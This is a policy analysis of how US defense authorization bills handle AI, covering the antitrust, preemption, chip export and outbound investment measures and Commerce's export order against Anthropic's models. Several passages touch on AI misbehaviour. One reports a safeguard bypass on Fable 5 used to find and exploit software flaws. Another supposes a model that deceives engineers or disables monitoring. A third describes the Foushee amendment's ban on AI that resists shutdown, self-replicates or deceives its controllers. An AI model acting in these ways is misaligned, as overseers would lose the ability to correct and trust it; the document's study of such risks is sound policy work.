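The exemption had gone further than that entry suggests. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Semafor, September 17), Gold (2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow version in the defense bill earlier in the year. Since the full Senate never voted on any amendments, "secured" probably means the bill's managers had agreed to include it. Senator Jim Banks's office used the same word on July 14 for his AI OVERWATCH Act, which was then in the manager's amendment. Democrats blocked the bill that afternoon,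 so neither measure got a floor debate.

Most of the public objections came later, as the idea of a coordinated slowdown attracted more attention. On September 15 two Senate Republicans criticized antitrust exemptions for AI companies (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). That month FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The FTC would have received the companies' notices under Latta's version, but the senators had already removed the agency from their version in July.

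In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning that established companies were using the law to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The accusation fits poorly with an agreement that only delays releases, since a start-up outside the agreement could keep releasing models and win customers while the largest developers waited. It fits better with an agreement that restricts what outsiders can buy or build. Law360 also says the companies asked for a "broad" exemption, whereas Gold calls the senators' version "narrow", so the administration may have been criticizing a broader exemption than the one Schiff and Banks wrote.

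As of the morning of December 7, the final text was unpublished, and it was unclear whether it included the exemption. If the exemption was left out, any of these objectors could be responsible, as could the leaders of the House and Senate judiciary committees, which handle antitrust law. The lack of a Senate debate could also be enough to explain the omission.

### Preemption of state AI laws, November and December 2025

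In 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried to use closed negotiations to reverse a public defeat. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a similar measure from Trump's budget bill, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise then led an effort to add one to the FY2026 defense bill while negotiators were finishing it, according to *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* (Mitchell, November 19, 2025).

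Trump publicly supported the effort, writing on social media, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) identified White House AI adviser David Sacks as the campaign's other leader and reported that tech lobbyists were also pushing for it. The White House and its allies were still pressing for the language on December 1, according to Everett's *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025).

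In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie lists state lawmakers from both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions among the opponents of a ban on state AI laws. Rogers, whose defense bill would have carried the ban, reportedly didn't want it there either. Scalise gave up on including it in the bill on December 2, and the text released on December 7 omitted it. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that same week.

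The ban failed without a vote, which left existing safety rules in place. The small group of negotiators refused to remove those rules, so closed negotiations do not always let industry quietly remove regulation.

### The GAIN AI Act, September to December 2025

Banks's GAIN AI Act failed in the same talks. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers first access to advanced AI chips before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Wicker put it in his manager's amendment in September 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the Senate passed a defense bill containing it in October.

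Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the chip export measure from their defense bill. According to Akin Gump, the administration wanted to sell American chips around the world and thought the measure could conflict with its recent chip deals with China. Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes that the House had already passed its own defense bill without the measure, by 231 to 196. The negotiators could therefore accept the House's position by leaving the measure out of the final bill, which they did in December.

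Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, lobbied against the act. At a televised Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks sponsored the bill and had an obvious interest in blaming Nvidia for its defeat, but he was also the person the lobbyists were trying to persuade.

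### The chip bills in the FY2027 package

Banks and his allies tried again in 2026 with three bills, all of which would impose duties or restrictions on private companies:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centers and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for some other chip sales.
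- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips they send abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three measures with bipartisan support, according to the news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. After the Senate's defense bill and its manager's amendment stalled, the measures could get into this year's act only through the private talks.

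By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal reports that Scott gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He had not signaled his support before, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Until that morning Scott could apparently have kept the bills out by himself, and his approval moved them most of the way to becoming law.

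The talks also weakened the bills. The ban on Blackwell sales had shrunk from two years to 18 months by the time it reached the manager's amendment. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The negotiated version would let them do so with US permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so it benefits from the change, but that doesn't show that ASML asked for it. The Dutch and Japanese governments might also have wanted the change.

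The chip bills are the best evidence that closed negotiations can help a sponsor who wants to regulate private companies. They had committee votes, bipartisan support and the approval of the relevant chairs. A safety duty for AI developers has none of these yet. On December 7, even the chip bills still depended on the final text and the president's signature.

### Did lobbying decide the outcomes?

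Companies lobby on these bills and have good reason to concentrate on the last stage. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called the 2025 defense act "the last train leaving the station" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large tech company, and that AI developers discussed antitrust with officials during the same period.

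Spending figures like these can't show whose lobbying succeeded. Lobbying disclosures list a client's total spending and the issues its lobbyists raised, but they don't divide the money by bill, and clients don't have to disclose which side they took. The disclosures therefore don't show whether all of Banks's $5 million went toward defeating one act. Better evidence would be a negotiator admitting that a company's objection changed his mind, or final wording that matched a company's draft, but neither has come to light in these four cases.

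The outcomes themselves provide a rough test:

| Provision | Tech companies | White House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption, 2025 | Many wanted it | Wanted it | Negotiators left it out |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia opposed it | Opposed it | Negotiators left it out |
| Chip bills, 2026 | Many opposed them in July | No public position in July | Scott approved them in December; final text pending |
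| Antitrust exemption, 2026 | AI companies asked for one; Google endorsed the July bill | Criticized the companies' request | Final text pending |

Preemption failed even though the industry wanted it and the White House wanted it at least as much, which suggests that neither usually gets its way. The GAIN AI Act's failure is the one most often blamed on lobbying, but Nvidia and the White House both opposed the bill, so its failure can't show which of them mattered more. Their opposition wasn't independent either. Faisal writes that Nvidia had White House backing, and a company that persuades the president's advisers may not need to persuade many senators.

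White House opposition explains the GAIN AI Act's failure somewhat better than lobbying alone, because Sacks had intervened directly and the president can threaten to veto a bill that negotiators have spent months writing. But the Senate passed the measure in October despite Sacks's request in September. It failed only after the House joined the talks, so the lack of a matching House provision may have mattered as much as White House opposition or lobbying.

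The chip bills could help distinguish between these explanations, but not conclusively. On November 21 PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Bessent saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Scott approved the bills 12 days later anyway. However, Bessent's remark wasn't a veto threat, and Banks had presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to write Trump's own restrictions into law, which makes it harder for the White House to fight than the GAIN AI Act was. Nvidia's position also seems to have changed, since Banks complained at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support what his company had once paid to defeat. If the bills become law, their passage wouldn't necessarily show that Congress had overcome determined opposition from the White House or Nvidia.

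The results match what committee leaders agreed to more closely than what companies or the White House wanted. Preemption lacked the leaders' agreement, and the chip bills had it by December 3. But lobbying could be one reason the leaders agreed or refused, and a company's phone call to a chair would not show up in the bill's text.

The same negotiators also have to reconcile the Senate committee's reporting requirement for large Pentagon AI contractors with the House's voluntary guidance. They could choose one, combine the two, or drop both, and no member of Congress would have to vote separately on the decision.

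## Export controls and investment screening in the 2019 defense act

The FY2019 defense act is the best precedent for regulating private companies through a defense bill. Trump signed it on August 13, 2018, and one of its titles contained two laws that had little to do with running the military. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) gave the government more power over foreign investors and the American companies that take their money. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers anyone who sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Both laws impose duties directly on companies, even those that never sell anything to the government, whereas Section 889 of the act matters mainly to companies that want federal business.

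### Screening foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, has examined foreign purchases of American companies since 1975. Before 2018 it could review "mergers, acquisitions, or takeovers" but not new businesses that foreigners started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)* (2018). Filing was voluntary, but the president could still order a buyer that hadn't filed to sell the company later.

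Under those rules, a Chinese fund could buy 10 percent of an American chip start-up, put an observer on its board and study its designs without CFIUS review, because it had not gained control. FIRRMA lets CFIUS review noncontrolling investments like this one if the American company deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investment must also give the investor more than a financial return, such as a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a say in decisions about the technology.

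FIRRMA also made filing mandatory for some deals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020), the parties must file when an investor is buying at least 25 percent of an American business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor. The Treasury later used its power under the law to require filing for many investments in companies whose technology would need an export license to reach the investor's country. The parties must file at least 30 days before they close the deal. If they don't, the Treasury can fine them up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

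After a full filing, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Courts can't review the president's final decision.

### Licensing exports

The Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The statute behind this system expired in 2001, and presidents kept the system running for 17 years by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave it a permanent legal basis, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

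Most exporters never need a license. In 2019, only 0.4 percent of American exports, by value, required one. Commerce approved about 85 percent of that year's license applications for physical goods and denied about 1 percent. It returned most of the rest without a decision.

Section 1758 of the act targets technologies not yet on the control list. It requires Commerce, the Pentagon, the State Department, the Energy Department and other agencies to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. After the public has had a chance to comment, Commerce decides which exports need a license. At a minimum, it must require one for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. CFIUS also treats these technologies as critical, so a single decision by Commerce can trigger both export controls and investment screening.

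Congress left the choice of technologies to the agencies. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee marked up the bill in April 2018, its chairman, Ed Royce, said the bill would close gaps involving "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence". That November, the Commerce Department included AI and machine learning among 14 categories it might control. The department then wrote narrow rules, as industry groups had urged. The controls that the Congressional Research Service listed in June 2021 covered only specific items, such as certain chambers for growing biological agents and software that automates the analysis of geospatial images. Some members of Congress complained about the pace. An AI safety law that told an agency to identify "dangerous capabilities" could easily lead to similar delays and narrow rules.

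### How the two laws got into the bill

Both laws came from outside the armed services committees. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Representative Robert Pittenger, a North Carolina Republican, introduced FIRRMA in November 2017. It went to the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees, which oversee CFIUS. ECRA came from House Foreign Affairs. The two House committees worked closely together. Five days before his own committee took up ECRA, Royce attended a Financial Services subcommittee's hearing on FIRRMA, recorded in the House Financial Services Committee's *H.R. 4311, The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2018).

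On May 22, 2018, the Senate Banking Committee unanimously adopted a rewrite of FIRRMA by its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to the law firm Covington (2018). The Senate added FIRRMA to its defense bill and passed the bill on June 18. Eight days later, the House voted 400 to 2 to pass its own version of FIRRMA as a separate bill (JD Supra, 2018), which contained more of the export-control text than the Senate's version. A formal conference committee then reconciled the two chambers' bills.

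When the negotiators met in July, each chamber had already passed its own version of an investment law, written by the responsible committees. The negotiators had to settle the differences, a much smaller job than designing a new system of regulation in private.

Companies also had months to object, and they won a major change. As introduced, FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some outbound deals, such as an American company licensing its technology and know-how to a joint venture in China. IBM and other companies objected, arguing that export controls were the right tool for the problem. Congress dropped the idea from FIRRMA and wrote section 1758 instead. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* traces this shift to concerns about the investment bill. For the joint venture, the government would now check whether particular technologies needed an export license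 rather than review the whole deal. Companies still faced regulation, but through a system they knew and preferred.

The White House also helped. Trump reportedly endorsed FIRRMA as an alternative to new restrictions on Chinese investment that he had been considering. By contrast, he objected to a measure in the same Senate bill that would have reversed a settlement letting ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, resume buying American parts. The negotiators dropped it, although it had bipartisan support and was aimed at China like the other two. The comparison is imperfect because Trump's own administration had just made the ZTE deal.

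### Investment in the other direction

Congress used a defense bill for a similar purpose in December 2025. The FY2026 act included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which covers Americans who invest in AI and other sensitive technologies in China and other "countries of concern". Depending on the deal, an investor may have to notify the Treasury or may be barred from investing.

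Like the 2018 laws, the COINS Act built on an existing program, which President Biden had ordered the Treasury to create in 2023. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the COINS Act wrote the program into statute without immediately changing those rules and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new ones. The new rules will extend the program to countries such as Russia and Iran and to more technologies, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

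An earlier attempt had failed. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to amend that year's defense bill with a weaker version, which only required investors to notify the government. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired House Financial Services, opposed it, and the final bill left it out despite the Senate vote. His successor, French Hill, backed the version that became law. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, praised its inclusion as "an important step", MeriTalk reported.

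### Would an AI safety rule meet the same conditions?

| | 2018 investment and export laws | 2025 outbound investment law | General safety duty on AI developers, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | CFIUS and Commerce licensing, both decades old | Treasury program in force since January 2025 | CAISI tests models by agreement |
| Foreign target | Mainly China | China and other countries of concern | Only for some risks, such as theft of model weights |
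| Responsible committees | Wrote and approved the laws | Leaders agreed after an earlier refusal | No vote on the FRONTIER Act |
| White House | Supported FIRRMA | Kept Biden's program; Trump signed the law | Rejected mandatory licensing in a June 2026 order |

An AI safety duty doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, but some of them matter more than others. The outbound measure failed in 2023 even though it already had a foreign target and the support of an executive order, which suggests that the agreement of the responsible committees matters a great deal. Guthrie's position on the FRONTIER Act is therefore a bigger problem for a sponsor than the bill's regulation of American companies.

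The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in the FY2021 defense act, suggests that a sponsor could perhaps do without a foreign target. Its reporting duty fell almost entirely on domestic companies, and it created a registry that hadn't existed before. But the House Financial Services Committee had approved the bill, and the House had passed it as a standalone bill in 2019, so none of these laws shows that a sponsor could succeed without the support of the committees with jurisdiction.

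FIRRMA also offers a partial precedent for making CAISI's voluntary tests mandatory, because it required some foreign investors to make CFIUS filings that had previously been voluntary. However, companies already had a good reason to file voluntarily, since the president could undo their deals. CAISI can't undo the release of a model, so Congress would have to create an enforcement power as well as require developers to take part.

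Congress could also follow the route of the outbound investment law, in which a president starts a program by executive order and Congress later makes it permanent. Biden's 2023 reporting order for AI developers could have been the first step, but Trump revoked it. His order of June 2, 2026 instead set up voluntary cooperation with developers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A future president could start a new program, but Congress would have to wait for it to exist before writing it into law.

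### What these laws can do to an AI developer

Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf state wants to buy 3 percent of an American AI developer and place an observer on its board. CFIUS could review the deal and might bar the observer from seeing model weights or security plans. It couldn't use the review to regulate the developer's ordinary releases to Americans. A developer with no foreign investors would have no reason to deal with CFIUS. The outbound law would matter only if the developer invested abroad, for example by buying part of a Chinese AI company.

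Export law comes closer to regulating AI models directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold that the FRONTIER Act uses. Developers would have needed a license to send those weights to most countries, but not to train the models or sell access to them within the United States.

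The rule never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

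### The order against Anthropic

By then, Commerce had used the 2018 export law far more aggressively. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in every country, including the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

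Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). The legal grounds for Anthropic's letter were section 1758, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models.

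The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws the company had seen as minor and argued that other public models could find them too.

The order's legal basis was doubtful, mainly because a customer who sends a prompt to a model receives an answer, not the model itself. Commerce had issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*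 finds this unconvincing. It points out that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The House also seems to have doubted Commerce's power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such access. He still considers the order's legal framework plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves count as controlled technology.

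Four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, also questioned in a June 18 letter whether Commerce had followed section 1758's requirements for interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter, which CAISI tested, to block the reported technique. Spencer Fane noted that Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement but didn't define what would count as a breach or give Anthropic a way to appeal.

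Commerce used an export law from a defense bill to get safety commitments from a domestic AI developer, which is more than any other provision of a defense act has done. But only one company made commitments, and only after Commerce's order had forced that company's newest products offline. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least come with a hearing.

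### Why control over exports isn't control over AI safety

Americans lost access to the models under the order only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. If it had been able to check every user's citizenship or residency, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without a license, and the order would not have reduced the danger of an American using the model to attack a hospital.

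Export law applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. A developer could train a model in California, skip every safety test, use the model to run the company's research and sell it only to Americans, all without exporting anything. The Commerce Department would have no export license application to deny. If the model deceived the company's engineers or disabled its monitoring, export law wouldn't require the developer to tell anyone.

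Export controls also cover one important kind of transfer inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. A control on model weights could therefore stop a developer's foreign engineers from working on them, unless they are permanent residents or otherwise exempt. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the researchers who would fix a model's problems. The control would restrict who can work on the model without setting a safety standard for it.

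Export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the January 2025 rule exempted models whose weights were public. Under that rule, a developer would have needed a license to send its weights to a single laboratory in China, but not to post them online. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer can't take weights back once it has published them.

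Congress could change the law to require a license to publish model weights. That would control what Americans may publish to other Americans, which raises free speech questions that a ban on shipping weights to China mostly avoids. Courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Such a law would also regulate how companies release models in the United States, so its sponsor would struggle to keep it away from the commerce committees.

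## Studies, briefings and pilot programs as the usual AI content of defense bills

The export law that Commerce used against Anthropic is an unusual thing to find in a defense act. Most AI provisions in these acts require the Pentagon to study AI, try it out or write a policy about it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown University project that runs the AGORA database, counts 37 AI-related sections in the FY2026 act. Its list for the FY2025 act has 22. Summaries by the observatory, the Congressional Research Service, Kraus and GovWin describe 28 of the FY2026 act's AI provisions clearly enough to sort them by what Congress ordered and who has to do it.

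| Main order | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2026 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or briefing | 4 | 3 | 1061, 1542, 6708 |
| Strategy, policy, guidance or working group | 9 | 8 | 914, 1512, 1533, 1534, 1535, 6601, 6603, 6616 |
| Pilot program or other project | 8 | 8 | 224, 225, 347, 350, 547, 1007, 1234, 5301 |
| Binding rule on a department | 1 | 7 | 245, 1515, 1531, 1532, 6602, 6604, 6703 |
| Contract condition | 0 | 1 | 1513 |
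| Direct duty on private parties | 0 | 1 | The COINS Act, counted as one |
| Total | 22 | 28 | |

The table lists each section once, under the main thing it orders. The first three rows hold 19 of the 28 FY2026 provisions, or about two-thirds. If the observatory's 37 provisions include all 28 and the other nine are all binding rules, those rows would still hold slightly more than half of the 37.

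No provision in the table, including section 1513 and the COINS Act, imposes a general safety duty on AI developers.

Several sections could reasonably go in another row. The DeepSeek ban in section 1532 also applies to contractors' Pentagon work, so it is partly a contract condition. Section 1513 calls for security requirements but could count as a policy until the Pentagon writes them. Section 224 allows but does not require the defense secretary to set up AI research institutes, and section 1007 only "encourages" the military to use AI in financial audits, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007*.

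Section 6602, in the intelligence division, requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI works, including whether it is safe and lawful. They must also develop model contract terms, but Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that they don't have to put those terms in a contract.

### Earlier and later bills

Congress set seven binding rules for departments in FY2026, up from one in FY2025, though three of the seven keep out Chinese products or companies. The FY2025 count might miss a few rules because the observatory describes most of that year's sections in a single line. The count also leaves out a subtitle on AI that the observatory summarizes as one item, covering things such as computing infrastructure and budget plans. The law firm Mintz (2024) likewise described the FY2025 AI provisions as pilot programs and initiatives to help the government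 adopt AI.

The FY2027 bills mostly continue the pattern. Headings in a House Armed Services Committee draft include a framework for deploying AI models quickly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. The important exception is the Senate committee bill's reporting rule for large AI contractors, which would be a contract condition.

The two chambers also differ on autonomous weapons. The House committee's bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, although President Trump told the Pentagon on June 5 to do so within 90 days. The Senate committee's bill would write much of the policy into law, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A proper count for FY2027 won't be possible until the text is final.

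### The steering committee and the assessment team

Two of the FY2026 provisions deal with the most capable AI systems. Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the heads of the Pentagon's research and purchasing offices.

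*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the committee to write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including artificial general intelligence. The final act doesn't define that term, but Kraus notes that an earlier version described it as AI that could match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The committee must also forecast where AI is heading, study what adversaries might do with it and propose ways for people to override it.

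This is a very broad assignment for a body that has to meet only once every three months. It might meet just three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues add that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its senior members may hand the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report while leaving the difficult disagreements for later. But because its members are senior, the committee could change Pentagon policy quickly if its leaders wanted to.

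Section 1533 is more practical. It orders a "cross-functional team", led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security, documentation of how a model was developed and compliance with ethical principles. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives the schedule:

- June 1, 2026: set up the team
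- January 1, 2027: choose the offices that will lead on particular uses of AI
- June 1, 2027: finish the framework
- January 1, 2028: finish assessing all "major" AI systems.

A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports the department's work, and it is connected to an important information system. If 40 officers used a powerful model to plan cyberattacks, section 1533 wouldn't require the Pentagon to assess it. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar criticism, since the most consequential systems may have few users.

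The section sets no consequences for a system that performs badly. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) observes that it also doesn't require a list of prohibited uses, unlike the framework the Biden administration issued in 2024. The section could still affect developers if the Pentagon started demanding detailed documentation before buying a model, which would depend on how the team writes the framework.

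The framework's schedule is slow for AI. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing process so that it could start using the newest models quickly. That deadline fell in early October 2026, about eight months before the framework is due.

Pilot programs are even more limited. Section 347 directs the Pentagon to try commercial AI for logistics in two military exercises during fiscal 2026, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 347* (2025). For each exercise, officials must pick a product, giving priority to small or unconventional software firms, and brief Congress within 30 days of the exercise on whether the product helped. A software company might gain a customer, but the pilot doesn't require any company to do something it hasn't agreed to.

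### The Foushee amendment

Valerie Foushee's amendment to this year's House bill looks like another study. Its title describes a "review of risks", and the Pentagon would have 180 days to report on the catastrophic and other significant risks of its own advanced AI. The review would cover autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, AI that resists shutdown, and cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The Pentagon would have to publish an unclassified summary within 30 days of sending the report to Congress.

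The revised text that the House Rules Committee posted on June 23 goes much further than its title. It would stop the Pentagon from spending money on:

- AI for domestic surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act or would require a warrant if police did it
- advanced AI that the defense secretary found to pose an unacceptable risk to human control
- AI that would enable the autonomous or semi-autonomous use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
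- advanced AI that could do certain things without human authorization, such as improve itself, copy itself to new computers or deceive the people controlling it.

For the second ban, the Pentagon would first write regulations setting out its criteria and tests, and a developer could respond before the secretary made a finding. The fourth ban has no such process and would apparently take effect as soon as the bill became law, months before the review was finished.

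The fourth ban is also very wide, because it would cover a model that *could* behave in one of these ways after "reasonably foreseeable" use or modification. Read literally, that might exclude most frontier models, since a determined tester can often get a model to deceive someone. The amendment defines advanced AI as anything trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

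The spending bans may help explain why the amendment never got a vote, since the Rules Committee allowed votes on many amendments that asked only for reports. Foushee might have had a better chance of getting a vote on the review alone, but that measure would have been much weaker.

### Why committees keep choosing this form

An order to study the Pentagon's AI stays within the armed services committees' jurisdiction, so sponsors don't need another committee chair's permission. Such an order also seems cheap. Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the COINS Act's investment rules, according to Kraus, but set aside nothing for the steering committee.

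Companies have little reason to object to a study, and some gain from a pilot program. Committee staff can usually settle the details by changing a deadline or who receives a report, which is much easier than bargaining over a duty on developers.

The FY2026 negotiations fit this explanation. GovWin found that the final act included nearly all the AI provisions from its earlier survey of the drafts. The ban on state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act failed, but both were so controversial that their failure doesn't prove that a provision's form determines whether it passes.

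Even modest provisions can need defending to stay in a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says it helped keep section 1533 in the bill during the final negotiations. The negotiators dropped a House plan for two to 12 generative AI projects on national security, even though it concerned the government's own work.

### A substitute for rules, or preparation for them?

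A skeptic would say that studies let members of Congress claim credit for dealing with AI while avoiding a fight over rules. This criticism fairly applies to the steering committee, because senior officials already have the authority to discuss advanced AI and Congress hasn't required any particular action in response to their report. Toh similarly worries that the new standards for intelligence agencies could become a "box-checking exercise" if nobody turns words like "safety" into specific requirements.

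The more hopeful view is that studies can supply the definitions, trained staff and evidence that a later rule needs. Defense acts do reuse earlier definitions. Sections 1533 and 1535 both take their definition of AI from the FY2019 act, so their drafters did not have to argue about it in 2025.

The FY2019 act also created a study body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, that led to a binding rule. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the temporary panel of technology executives, researchers and former officials. In 2020 it recommended that the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the department's top leadership. The FY2021 act then required the director to report to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon later merged the center into the office whose head now leads the section 1533 team.

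Section 6601 of the FY2026 act told the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments, a job that Kraus says falls to the agency's AI Security Center. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but Gillibrand's June bill would use the existing center to receive contractors' incident reports.

AI for financial audits has made less progress. The FY2025 and FY2026 acts both encouraged the Pentagon to use it, in sections with the same number and almost the same title. This summer the House added another audit provision to the FY2027 bill. So far, none of these provisions has led to a requirement to use AI in the audits.

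A 2025 assignment on AI risks also seems to have led to nothing. Section 225 of the FY2025 act required the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council, a Pentagon body, to assess AI models for national security risks and recommend new laws. A year later, Congress assigned the section 1533 team to develop an assessment framework, in a section that doesn't mention the council. The council may have advised Congress privately, but the new section doesn't visibly build on its work.

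These cases support the hopeful view for rules about how the Pentagon organizes itself and uses AI, but much less so for rules on private developers. The section 1533 team will learn how military users handle AI, but it won't necessarily learn how a developer protects its weights or monitors the models its own engineers use. The Pentagon could ask about both, but Congress hasn't told the team to.

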